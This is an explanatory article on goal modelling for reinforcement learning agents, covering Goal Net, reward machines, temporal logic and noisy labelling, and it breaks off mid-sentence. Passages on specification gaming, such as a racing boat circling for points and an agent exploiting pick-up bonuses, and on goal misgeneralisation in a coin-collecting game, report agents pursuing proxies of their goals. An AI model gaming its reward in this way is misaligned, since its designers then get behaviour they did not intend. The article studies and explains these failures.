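# Goal modelling for deep reinforcement learning agents

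## What a goal model is and what it is for

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the results with numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network, and nobody can read the agent's goal from those weights. In goal modelling, a designer describes the agent's goals and how they relate, using a diagram, a state machine or a logical formula. The designer then uses this description to steer training, to stop certain actions or to test the finished agent. The name comes from *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Leung, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which describes training agents with the help of a kind of goal diagram called Goal Net. Most of the relevant research uses other names.

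The simplest test task in that paper, "two keys", already contains most of the difficulties. It takes place on a 13 by 13 grid built with Minigrid, a toolkit for simple grid worlds. A target square lies in a closed room in the bottom right quadrant. The room has a yellow door and a green door, and a key of each colour lies somewhere outside. The agent can move forward, turn left or right, pick up a key and open a door. In each attempt, or episode, it has 300 steps to fetch a key, open the matching door and reach the target. At the start of every episode, the program scatters the agent and the keys outside the room, moves the target to a random square inside it and sometimes swaps the doors. The agent therefore cannot rely on a memorised route, and the better key depends on the layout.

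### Policies, rewards and Q-values

At every step the environment is in some state *s*, which in two keys is a table of the type, colour and status of the object on each square. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state and hands back a reward *r*. The policy is the rule that picks the action, here a neural network. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, sets how much less. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

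Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that an agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. A deep Q-network, which Leung and colleagues use, takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of the Q-value for each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed the action, plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

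In two keys, the agent receives a single reward, when it reaches the target. The reward is 1 − 0.9·(n/300), where n is the number of steps taken, so it is 0.82 after 60 steps and 0.1 after 300, the last step allowed. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the start of the 60-step route is about 0.45.

A well-trained network might put out 0.45 for "turn left" and 0.43 for "move forward". These numbers rank the actions, but they would be the same whether the agent was turning left for the yellow key, for the green door behind it, or because of some pattern of walls that happened to go with success in training. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a 2024 paper on logical task descriptions, argues more generally that policies learned from step-by-step rewards are hard to understand because their overall intent is hard to express. Watching the agent is of limited help,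 since several different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Yu, Wan and colleagues note in their 2025 survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Someone programmed the reward function, but the agent usually gets only its output. Toro Icarte and colleagues object that this hides whatever structure the programmer had in mind.

### Propositions, traces and the goal model

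To write a goal down, the designer first needs a set of propositions, which are statements about the environment that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent holds the yellow key". A labelling function is the program or detector that determines which propositions are true. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), it takes a state and returns the set of propositions true in that state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give it the previous state and the action, so it can label events as well.

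Running the labelling function over an episode yields a trace, the sequence of sets of true propositions. For a successful episode in two keys, leaving out the many steps at which nothing changes, the trace might be:

{ } → {yellow key} → {yellow key, yellow door open} → {yellow key, yellow door open, at target}

The route, the turns and the dead ends are gone, leaving only the part of the episode that a person would mention when asked how it went.

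A goal model is an explicit description of the agent's goals and how they relate, kept separate from the policy. In a grid with two keys, the goal model could be to either get the yellow key and open the yellow door or get the green key and open the green door, and then reach the target. Because this description refers only to propositions, it holds for every layout of the grid. It would also hold for a different network, or for a robot in a real building, provided that someone writes a labelling function for it. Alur and colleagues call such descriptions abstract specifications. In practice, the vocabulary often includes a little more than true and false values. The labelling function of Leung and colleagues also returns coordinates, since an agent can do little with "reach the target" without a location.

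### Policies that take the goal as an input

An ordinary policy serves one purpose, fixed by the reward it was trained on. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the current goal along with the state, so an agent can use the same network to fetch the yellow key in one episode and the green one in the next. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) gave an early algorithm for such changing goals. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, shows how to express such a goal as reward. The agent receives a positive reward in the goal situation and zero everywhere else, and discounting makes it prefer to arrive sooner.

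Deep learning made the idea practical on a larger scale. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single function V(s, g) to estimate the return from state *s* when the goal is *g*. They hoped it would work for goals not used in training, and to a degree it did. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it could guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

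When rewards arrive only at the goal, an untrained agent may never earn one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by treating whatever the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose the two-keys agent receives the goal "hold the green key", wanders about, and picks up the yellow key at step 40. All 40 steps earn zero reward under the green-key goal, so the agent can learn little from them. Hindsight relabelling stores the same steps a second time with the goal changed to "hold the yellow key". The last step now earns a reward of 1, and training can raise the Q-values of the moves that led up to it.

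Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the grid responds to them. The training algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. In a toy task where the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a deep Q-network solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it. Researchers still build on the method, for example in *GCHR* (2025), which starts from relabelled episodes.

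A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as an input, so we can see which goal it was given but not how the network has learned to use it. An agent given the goal "green key" may still head for the nearer key if that worked often enough in training.

### From the designer's intention to the agent's behaviour

The phrase "the agent's goal" could refer to at least four things.

| | What it is | In two keys |
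|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designer wants, written down correctly or not | Reach the target in time, without doing anything the designer would object to |
| Goal model | The explicit description | A key, then the matching door, then the target |
| Training reward | The numbers that training maximises | 1 − 0.9·(n/300) on arrival, nothing for keys or doors |
| Behavioural goal | The goal that best explains what the trained policy does, also in situations absent from training | Unknown until someone investigates |

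(The reward in the table is the environment's own. The training method of Leung and colleagues adds an internal reward for reaching subgoals.)

The closest published forerunner of goal modelling is the three-level scheme in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021). The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective built into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. According to *AI and safety*, a mailing-list post (Alexander, 2018), DeepMind's safety blog was already using "ideal" and "revealed" in this sense three years earlier. Goal modelling splits the design specification into the written goal and the reward, because they are separate objects and may not match.

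**From intention to goal model.** People often leave some of what they want out of a goal model. Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot that should move a mug from one place to another, where the designer also wants the mug and everything near it to stay intact. In the two keys example, a designer might want the agent to leave the green key for someone else but forget to specify this. An agent that follows the goal model perfectly will then take the green key whenever it is closer. Neither better training nor testing the agent against the model helps, because the agent already satisfies the model. A designer can also specify too much. A model that requires the yellow key rules out good solutions for no reason.

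**From goal model to reward.** Suppose the goal is "reach the target within 300 steps". One policy succeeds in 90% of episodes but needs 250 steps, and another succeeds in 60% and needs 60. Under the goal model, the first is better because it succeeds more often. The two-keys reward is 0.25 for a success at 250 steps and 0.82 for one at 60, so the first policy averages 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and the second averages 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.492. Training therefore favours the second. The designer may want to reward speed in this way, but the goal model only requires reaching the target within 300 steps.

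Discounting can cause the same reversal even when the reward is just 1 for success. A γ close enough to 1 would fix this case, but how close depends on how the environment behaves, which the learning algorithm does not know in advance. More generally, Alur and colleagues prove that no method can translate every formula of linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, into a discounted reward, even one with memory, and guarantee that the best policy for the reward is also a best policy for the formula. The 2024 paper *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this problem by using long-run average reward instead, but a learner then approaches a good policy only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes.

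Designers can also open this gap by adding bonuses meant to help the agent. If the two-keys agent could drop keys and earned a bonus for every pick-up, it might spend the episode picking up and dropping the same one. This is usually called specification gaming, and Rudner and Toner describe a real case in which a boat in a racing game circled a harbour collecting points and never finished the race. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add a bonus without changing the best policy, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls. The bonus is γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any score for states and s′ is the state after s. With this bonus, an agent that drops the key loses what it gained by picking it up.

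An agent can fail because it has not learned enough, but a more troubling failure is an agent that has learned a great deal and uses it to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known experiment in which an agent earned reward if and only if it collected a coin in a video game. In training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Although the reward was correct, the agent learned a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they mostly avoid taking a position on what the network represents internally. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that behave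 "as if" in pursuit of the proxy.

The agent's goal is also ambiguous in Two keys, because the target's room is always at the bottom right. "Get into the bottom right room and look around" and "find the target wherever it is" therefore fit the training episodes about equally well. Leung and colleagues drew their evaluation episodes from the same environment, so high scores on them are not evidence for one goal over the other.

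### Three uses, and where the idea came from

Most research uses the goal model to guide training. The model can supply subgoals, generate rewards or restrict which goals the agent may pursue next, all of which act on the link between the goal model and the reward. A designer can also use the model to block actions. A separate component, called a shield, compares the policy's next action with the model and overrides it if necessary, whatever goal the network may have learned. The third use is to check the finished policy. Alur and colleagues see this as one of the main advantages of logical specifications, since anyone can test a policy against them regardless of how training went. Such a test can reveal a bad reward or a policy that learned the wrong thing, but not a goal model that misstates the intention, because the test uses that model as its standard. Leung and colleagues use their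 goal model only for training and leave its use for safety, including goals of avoiding something, to future work.

Goal modelling for deep reinforcement learning agents draws on software engineering and machine learning. Goal models come from goal-oriented requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering that describes a system's purpose in terms non-technical stakeholders can follow, and breaks large goals into subgoals joined by "and" and "or". In 2006 Shen, Miao and two co-authors published Goal Net, which added the order in which goals may follow one another, so that a software agent could use the diagram while running. The machine learning research runs from Kaelbling's 1993 work on changing goals to universal value functions and hindsight relabelling. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines, finite-state machines that track progress on a task and output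 the reward. In 2021 Leung and colleagues, including Shen and Miao, combined the two fields by using a Goal Net to direct a goal-conditioned deep Q-network. They compared it with an agent that learned from reward machines based on the same diagrams.

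## Writing the goal down as a diagram, a state machine or a formula

Leung and colleagues turned a Goal Net into a reward machine for their comparison, which is easy with two keys because the task is a short series of things to reach. But a designer may also want the agent to avoid a patch of lava, to patrol forever, or to prefer the yellow key without requiring it. Each of these can be expressed in only some of the notations.

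### Goal diagrams from requirements engineering

i* (pronounced "i-star") is a standard language for goal diagrams. A goal with an AND-decomposition holds once all of its subgoals hold, and a goal with an OR-decomposition holds once any one of them does. The leaves of the diagram are tasks, which are concrete actions. The diagram can also include qualities, such as cost or reputation, which somebody wants to improve without specifying a level that would be enough. Liaskos, Khan and colleagues (2024) start from this vocabulary in *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning*.

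Drawn this way, the two keys example is a small tree. "Reach the target" requires both "get into the room" and "walk to the target". "Get into the room" requires either the yellow way or the green way, and the yellow way requires both "get the yellow key" and "open the yellow door". An AND-decomposition doesn't specify the order of these steps, so it would allow the agent to open the door before getting the key.

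KAOS, another of these languages, puts more emphasis on the world around the system. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model a car that must brake at pedestrian crossings. The top goal, Achieve[SafePedestrianCrossing], has two subgoals, each assigned to a component. The perception component must always detect a pedestrian crossing, and the braking component must always brake if there is one. The diagram also shows a domain property next to the subgoals, the assumption that the crossing is visible.

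The domain property is there because of a condition that comes from Zave and Jackson, two requirements researchers:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the assumptions about the domain, S for the specification of what the machine must do, and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that R holds in every situation where D and S hold. In thick fog the crossing is invisible, so D is false, and the car may hit someone even though both components meet their specifications. Two keys also relies on a domain assumption, that both keys lie outside the closed room. If the program put them inside, an agent that followed the goal model perfectly would never reach the target.

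When the machine is a trained network, S is partly unknown because nobody wrote the behaviour down. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore search for failures with a framework called REAL. A grammar lists the actors, surroundings and behaviours that a scenario may combine, and a search program runs the combinations in a driving simulator. A failure counts only if the system breaks a requirement in a scenario that its designers meant it to handle. The researchers tested a system that combined a learned pedestrian detector with an ordinary braking program. It failed to brake properly for some children who appeared small, for some people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

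The next step is to treat such a failure as evidence of an obstacle, the KAOS term for a circumstance that can stop a goal from holding. Engineers can then change the system, restate the requirement or make the domain assumptions more explicit. In the braking example, Bennaceur and colleagues take extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions were too loose. That may be right, but narrowing the domain assumptions, D, is also the easiest repair. It makes the condition true again without changing how the car behaves in fog. The search is also limited, as they acknowledge, to failures along dimensions that somebody put into the grammar.

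Goal diagrams can also include goals that may be sacrificed for others. The crossing diagram contains a soft goal, SmoothBraking, and emergency braking is an obstacle to it. Any sensible designer would give up smooth braking to save a pedestrian, but the diagram needs a way to record that preference. Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016) developed one in *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*. They report that i* had no construct for preferences and that reasoning about KAOS models is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question about every model.

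Their example is a meeting scheduler. Scheduling the meeting is mandatory, while low cost and a fast schedule are nice to have. "Fast" means strictly under five hours. Making the schedule by hand takes three hours and phoning the participants takes two, so the model contains the constraint

FastSchedule → ¬(ScheduleManually ∧ CallParticipants)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The designer attaches penalties and rewards to the optional goals, and a solver finds the best set of tasks or reports that the goals contradict each other. It copes with models of thousands of elements, although some problems that ask for an optimum limit it to hundreds. What comes out is a list of tasks to include. It is a plan for what to build, and an agent in the middle of an episode also needs to know what may come next.

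### Goal Net

In *Goal-Oriented Methodology for Agent System Development*, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2006) described a method for building agents around a diagram called a Goal Net. Each circle in the diagram is a goal, a state the agent wants to reach. Each rectangle is a transition, or action, that takes the agent from one goal to another, and arcs join the circles to the rectangles. *A Goal-oriented Approach to Agent Identification and Coordination* adds that every transition must have at least one input goal and one output goal, along with a list of tasks the agent may have to perform to get from one to the other.

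Some circles are composite, meaning they contain a smaller net, and the rest are atomic. A net has one root composite goal, which represents the whole task and contains a start goal and an end goal. The agent begins at the start goal, chooses one of the goals that the arcs allow, tries to reach it, and then chooses again. In the original methodology, developers supplied the algorithms for choosing the next goal and the actions that lead there. *Affective Teachable Agent in Virtual Learning Environment* (Borjigin, 2015) used Goal Nets this way for a virtual pupil whom schoolchildren teach, with separate nets for its learning, practice and emotions. Leung and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to make these choices.

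Some goals have no natural order. In a second task from Leung and colleagues, the agent sees a 3D building in first person and must visit a blue and a yellow marker, in either order, before it goes to the final goal. A Goal Net shows this with diamond-shaped arcs, which split the path in two and later rejoin it. The agent must complete both branches before it can continue past the point where they join.

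### Reward machines

Skipping the diagram and writing a reward function does not always work. The standard kind of reward function is Markov, which means that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers several ways to describe a task, such as a set of acceptable policies, and proves that for each of them there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

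A small example shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms and presses a left or a right button in each. The designer accepts either button, provided that the agent uses the same one in both rooms. Let f(x) be the total discounted reward the agent collects in the first room by pressing x, and g(y) the total in the second room by pressing y. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then

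f(left) + g(left) = f(right) + g(right) = M

where M is the highest possible return. The two mixed policies have returns f(left) + g(right) and f(right) + g(left). These add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

What the reward lacks is a memory of the button the agent pressed earlier. A reward machine supplies this memory. Parac and Ardon (2026) define it in *RM-VLM* as a tuple

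⟨U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩

U is a finite set of machine states and P is the set of propositions. The function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state, and δᵣ gives the reward for that transition. The machine starts in u₀. The accepting state u_A and the rejecting state u_R are optional, and the episode ends when the machine reaches either.

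In a standard example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent has to fetch coffee and bring it to the office desk. Three machine states are enough: u₀ for "no coffee yet", u₁ for "has coffee" and u_A for "delivered". If the agent passes the desk before it finds the coffee machine, the state remains u₀.

| Step | True propositions | Machine state before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
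| 2 | at desk | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | at coffee machine | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | at desk | u₁ → u_A | 1 |

The same proposition is true at steps 2 and 5, but only the second visit earns a reward. If the policy receives the machine state along with the environment state, the reward is Markov again, because u₁ records the relevant part of the past.

Designers usually write a logical condition on each transition because a list of label sets quickly becomes too long. Four propositions already give 16 possible sets. In an example from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), four of the 16 sets lead to the same next state. The condition a ∧ ¬c describes exactly those four and is easy to understand.

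A reward machine is a clumsier way to describe goals that can be reached in any order. For the two markers in the 3D building, Leung and colleagues had to add a state for "both reached". In general, the machine needs a state for every combination of finished goals, so collecting six objects in any order takes 2⁶ = 64 states. Restricting the order reduces the number of states. In one of Parac and Ardon's tasks, the agent must collect six objects, with both red ones before the blue ones and both blue ones before the green ones. By the same count, ten states are enough to track progress, plus a rejecting state for when the agent breaks the order.

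### Linear temporal logic and Büchi automata

In linear temporal logic, or LTL, the designer writes a single formula about the whole trace. Jackermeier and colleagues use this grammar:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

A formula φ can be "true" (⊤), a proposition p, the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and". X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. All other operators can be defined from these. "Or" (∨) comes from "not" and "and". F φ ("eventually φ") is short for ⊤ U φ. G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds if its negation never does.

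The coffee task becomes F(coffee ∧ F desk), which means that the agent is at the coffee machine at some step and at the desk at that step or a later one. The formula ¬a U b means that b must happen and a must stay false until it does. If b never happens, the formula is false, even if the agent always avoids a.

LTL formulas apply to infinite traces, so researchers often use a finite-trace version for tasks that end, such as those limited to 300 steps. But infinite traces give a meaning to goals such as F G green, "at some point enter the green area and never leave it again". No finite part of an episode can show whether the agent has satisfied this goal, because the agent might still leave later.

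To follow a formula step by step, a program first translates it into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads the trace and has some states marked as accepting. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run through the machine on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. Jackermeier and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, whose states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part. The only way from the initial part to the accepting part is a jump, written ε, that reads no input. Standard algorithms build an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

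Their example is F red ∨ F G green, which holds if the agent reaches red at some point, or if it at some point settles in green for good. From the start state q₀ there are two jumps:

- The jump ε₁ leads to q₁. When red becomes true, the automaton moves on to q₂, an accepting state, and stays there.
- The jump ε₂ leads to an accepting state in which the automaton remains for as long as green is true. One step outside green ends the run's chances.

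Suppose the agent enters green, leaves, then comes back and stays forever. A run that takes ε₂ during the first visit fails when the agent leaves, but a run that waits in q₀ and takes ε₂ during the second visit succeeds. The automaton accepts the trace because one successful run is enough. If the agent keeps going in and out of green and never touches red, every run fails, no matter when it jumps.

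The jump amounts to a prediction that the agent will not leave green again. Some device of this sort is needed because no Büchi automaton can accept exactly the traces of F G green if its current state and label always determine its next state. For a learning agent, the jump is one more action to choose, alongside turning left or moving forward.

A short formula can require a large automaton. For example, F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F d ∧ F e ∧ F f requires six things to happen, in any order. An automaton that tracks progress towards this goal needs the same 64 states as the reward machine, but a program generates them, so the designer doesn't have to draw them.

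### Two keys in three notations

In the Goal Net that Leung and colleagues drew for two keys, the composite goal "reach goal" contains two paths (actions in square brackets):

Start → [get yellow key] → yellow key → [open yellow door] → yellow door open → [navigate to goal] → End

Start → [get green key] → green key → [open green door] → green door open → [navigate to goal] → End

A reward machine for the same task needs six states:

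| Current state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | holds yellow key | u_Y | 0 |
| u₀ | holds green key | u_G | 0 |
| u_Y | yellow door open | u_YD | 0 |
| u_G | green door open | u_GD | 0 |
| u_YD or u_GD | at target | u_A | 1 |

The last column shows the rewards, which the Goal Net does not specify. Here, only reaching the target gives a reward. In most of the machines that Leung and colleagues used, reaching each goal along the way gave a reward of 1.

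In LTL, the task is one line:

F(yellow key ∧ F(yellow door ∧ F target)) ∨ F(green key ∧ F(green door ∧ F target))

These three versions of the goal differ when an agent picks up the yellow key, then the green key, and enters through the green door. The formula is true of this trace because the part after ∨ holds. The reward machine stays in u_Y, because only an open yellow door can move it on, so the agent gets no reward. The Goal Net has the same problem, because the only arc out of "yellow key" leads towards the yellow door. The problem doesn't arise if the agent can carry only one key. Otherwise, the designer has to add a state for holding both keys.

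Now put some lava on the grid, and require that the agent never touch it. In LTL, the designer puts brackets around the formula and adds

∧ G ¬lava

If lava only matters on the way to the target, ¬lava U target does the job instead.

The designer can also express the condition in the reward machine, but must add a rejecting state u_R, a transition to it on "lava" from each of the five unfinished states, and "and not lava" to every existing condition. Even then, discounting can again favour a fast policy over a reliable one. If reaching u_R gives a reward of 0, reaching the target gives 1 and γ is 0.99, a 20-step route with a 5% chance of touching lava is worth about 0.78, and a safe 60-step route about 0.55. The designer can give a reward of −10 for touching lava, but this sets a trade-off between lava and time that the instruction "never touch lava" did not contain. An agent that maximises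 the probability of satisfying the LTL formula would take the safe route.

The 2021 form of Goal Net cannot express the condition, because every circle stands for something to reach and no symbol exists for a condition that must hold throughout. A designer who drew "touched lava" as a circle would add it to the goals that the agent may choose to pursue. Leung and colleagues leave avoidance goals and maintenance goals (keep something true) for later extensions. In the older KAOS diagrams, a designer can write Always[StayOffLava] next to the goals to achieve.

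### What each notation can express

| | KAOS and i* diagrams | Goal Net, 2021 form | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Not through AND/OR alone | Arcs | Transitions | Nested F, or U |
| Any order | Default for AND | Diamond-shaped arcs | A state for each combination | Formulas joined by ∧ |
| Avoidance | "Always" goals in KAOS | No | Rejecting state, at a price | G ¬p |
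| Endless tasks | "Always" goals in KAOS | No, every net has an end goal | Loops that keep paying | G F p, F G p |
| Preferences | Soft goals, qualities, weights | No | Size of the rewards | No |
| Readability | Made for non-specialists | Made for non-specialists | Clear while small | Short, but takes training |

In endless tasks, rewarding a behaviour can give different results from defining it. One of Parac and Ardon's tasks is to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle again and again, and a reward machine that loops back to its first state expresses this well. For F G green, which requires the agent to eventually stay in green forever, a designer might reward the agent for every step it spends there. An agent that steps outside once in every hundred steps then collects 99% of the reward but fails the formula. Whether its behaviour is acceptable depends on why the designer wanted it in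 green. Staying in place 99% of the time would be excellent for a cleaning robot in its charging area but useless for a guard who must not leave a door.

Preferences, however, are easier to express in a reward machine than in LTL. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so a success after 60 steps and one after 299 count the same. "Prefer the yellow key, unless it is much further away" has no natural translation. In a reward machine, the designer can give a reward of 1 for arriving by the yellow door and 0.9 for the green one. With γ = 0.99, the agent will then accept a detour of up to about ten steps for the yellow key. The trade-off is explicit, though few designers would guess the length of the detour from the 0.9.

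Neither formalism can express everything. Parac and Ardon note that reward machines cannot count. A designer who knows there will be at most five deliveries can add a state for each, but "return as many cups as you took" needs infinitely many states if the number of cups has no upper limit. LTL cannot express this goal either, and it also cannot express some patterns that a small machine can. For example, Wolper showed in the early 1980s that no LTL formula can require p at every second step while leaving the steps in between free. A machine with two working states can do this.

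Leung and colleagues present Goal Net as a notation for people with little technical knowledge, and see this as its advantage over LTL. They may well be right about the two-keys task, whose diagram is very easy to follow. But they did not test the diagrams on any readers, and their experiments only measure how well agents learn.

### Who writes the goal model

A person usually writes the goal down. According to Parac and Ardon, applying a reward machine typically means designing both the machine and the labelling function by hand. In Goal Net, designers, who may be experts in the subject but not in programming, draw the goals, and developers write the functions behind them. Specifying goals by hand takes little time for small grids, but a designer with dozens of tasks will want help.

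*Towards Goal-based Generation of Reinforcement Learning Domain Simulations* (Liaskos, Khan and colleagues, 2022) proposes turning an extended i* diagram into the environment in which the agent trains. Besides the usual goals and tasks, the diagram contains preconditions and the possible effects of each task with their probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher has to organise a trip, and submitting the travel application succeeds with probability 0.8, goes through with critical errors with probability 0.15 and fails with probability 0.05.

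Translation rules turn the diagram into DT-Golog, a logic-based language for actions with uncertain outcomes. A Python program then uses the translation to simulate the agent's environment. At each step, the agent proposes a task, and the program checks whether the task is possible, draws one of the task's effects at random and returns the new state and the reward. The episode ends when the top goal is met. The program follows the interface of OpenAI Gym, a common toolkit for training environments, so ordinary reinforcement learning software can use it. The 2022 paper describes the design and reports no experiments.

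The 2024 version, iStar-RL, also makes the soft goals usable for training. In one example, a furniture maker can buy wood at home or abroad, and can build in-house or hire specialists. Each outcome raises or lowers qualities such as reputation. If domestic wood arrives on time but the in-house work turns out badly, reputation gains 1 and loses 1. If wood from abroad never arrives, reputation drops by 5 and the run ends, because nobody can build a cabinet without wood. Liaskos and colleagues call this a deadlock. The qualities are combined into one overall value, which is the agent's reward. They ran several popular learning algorithms on generated simulators to show that the approach is feasible.

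Besides the goal, a diagram of this kind contains the domain assumptions (the D in the KAOS condition) as a program the agent can practise on. If the real chance of a late delivery is 40% but the diagram uses 10%, the agent will learn a policy suited to a more reliable supplier than the real one. The 2022 paper includes the same caveat about the probabilities.

A newer approach is to describe the task in plain English and let a language model write the reward machine. In RM-VLM, the model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and suggests a set of propositions, then writes a machine for each task. Parac and Ardon tested this with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, on 12 tasks in a grid world, a robot manipulation scene and a 3D room. A typical description is "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box." They ran each task ten times and checked whether the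 machine accepted the same label sequences, up to length 15, as an expert-written one.

| What the language model received | Machines equivalent to the expert's |
|---|---|
| The expert's propositions | 120 of 120 |
| Only the propositions it had proposed itself | 114 of 120 |

The six failures were malformed machines, such as ones where the same label led to two different next states. A program can catch many errors like these before training starts.

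These results depend on having the model split each task into independent parts and write a small machine for each part, which a program then combined. When Parac and Ardon asked for the whole machine at once, the model failed in all ten runs on three of the robot tasks, even with the expert's propositions. One of the three was "Open both the drawer and the window." The robot can complete these tasks in more than one order, so a single machine has to include the different combinations of finished goals.

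The score of 114 out of 120 is a good result for translation, with some reservations. To compare machines that used different propositions, Parac and Ardon had the same language model translate between the two vocabularies, so a misunderstanding could in principle affect both the machine and the check. The descriptions were also short and almost unambiguous, and their writers already had a reward machine in mind, whereas someone who asks a robot to "tidy up a bit" has not yet decided what the machine should be. The agents in the same paper had success rates from 53% to 100% in the main experiment, but these rates don't reflect the generated machines because the agents trained with the expert-written machines and propositions.

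The reward machine still needs a labelling function. In RM-VLM, a vision-language model fills this role by judging from images which propositions are true, with some errors. ARM-FM, a 2025 system by Castanyer and colleagues, also generates reward machines with a language model, but as Parac and Ardon describe it, it implements the labelling function from the environment's source code. This works in a simulator, but a real kitchen has no source code from which a robot could determine whether a drawer is open.

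## Connecting the model's symbols to what the agent observes

Most published experiments take their labels from the simulator or from a function the designer wrote for that one environment. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) note that the large majority of research on temporal goals assumes the agent can observe the symbols perfectly.

Cameras and other sensors make mistakes. Suppose the two-keys agent had only a camera, and its detector mistook a yellow patch of floor for the yellow key in the agent's hand. The reward machine would move from u₀ to u_Y and could not move back. In the machines that reward each subgoal, the agent would also receive a reward of 1. It would then head for a door it could not open. If the detector instead missed a key the agent held, the machine would stay in u₀ and the agent would keep looking for keys.

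Everything else a designer does with the goal model depends on the same labels. If the detector misses a patch of lava, the shield lets the agent step onto it, the reward machine gives no penalty, and a later check of the trace finds no violation. Agreement among the three doesn't show that the agent avoided lava, because they all rely on the same detector.

### What a single detection is worth

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example based on the coffee task. The office is a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor has a sensitivity of 0.99, so it fires on 99% of the steps when the agent is at a coffee machine. It also has a specificity of 0.99, so it stays silent on 99% of the steps when the agent is somewhere else. If the sensor fires, how likely is it that the agent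 is at a coffee machine? Bayes' rule gives

P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

If an agent takes 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, it spends 200 of them at a coffee machine and 10,600 elsewhere. The sensor fires on 198 of the steps at a coffee machine and 106 of the others, so only 198 of the 304 detections, or about 65%, are correct. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, there would be 180 correct detections and 1,060 false ones, and the share that are correct would fall to about 15%.

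False detections also add up over an episode. At a false-positive rate of 1% per step, an episode of 300 steps contains about three false detections, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. A single false detection of coffee is enough to move an ordinary reward machine out of its "no coffee yet" state.

The 0.65 figure depends on where the agent goes as well as on the sensor. If a trained agent spent one step in ten at a coffee machine, the same sensor would be right about 92% of the times it fired. Parac and colleagues estimate the prior from how often each proposition occurs in the environment, and they don't update the sensor model as the agent learns.

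### Learning a reward machine from unreliable labels

A program that cannot be sure of the labels cannot be sure of the machine state either. It can instead keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. After the first coffee detection in the example, the belief is about 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁. The update rule is

b′(u′) = Σ P(L) · b(u) · [δᵤ(u, L) = u′]

The sum runs over all machine states u and all sets of propositions L. P(L) is the probability that exactly the propositions in L are true. The square bracket is 1 if the machine moves from u to u′ on L, and 0 otherwise.

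Parac and colleagues use this belief in Prob-IRM, a method that learns the reward machine and the policy together. Nobody has to write the machine by hand. The method works as follows:

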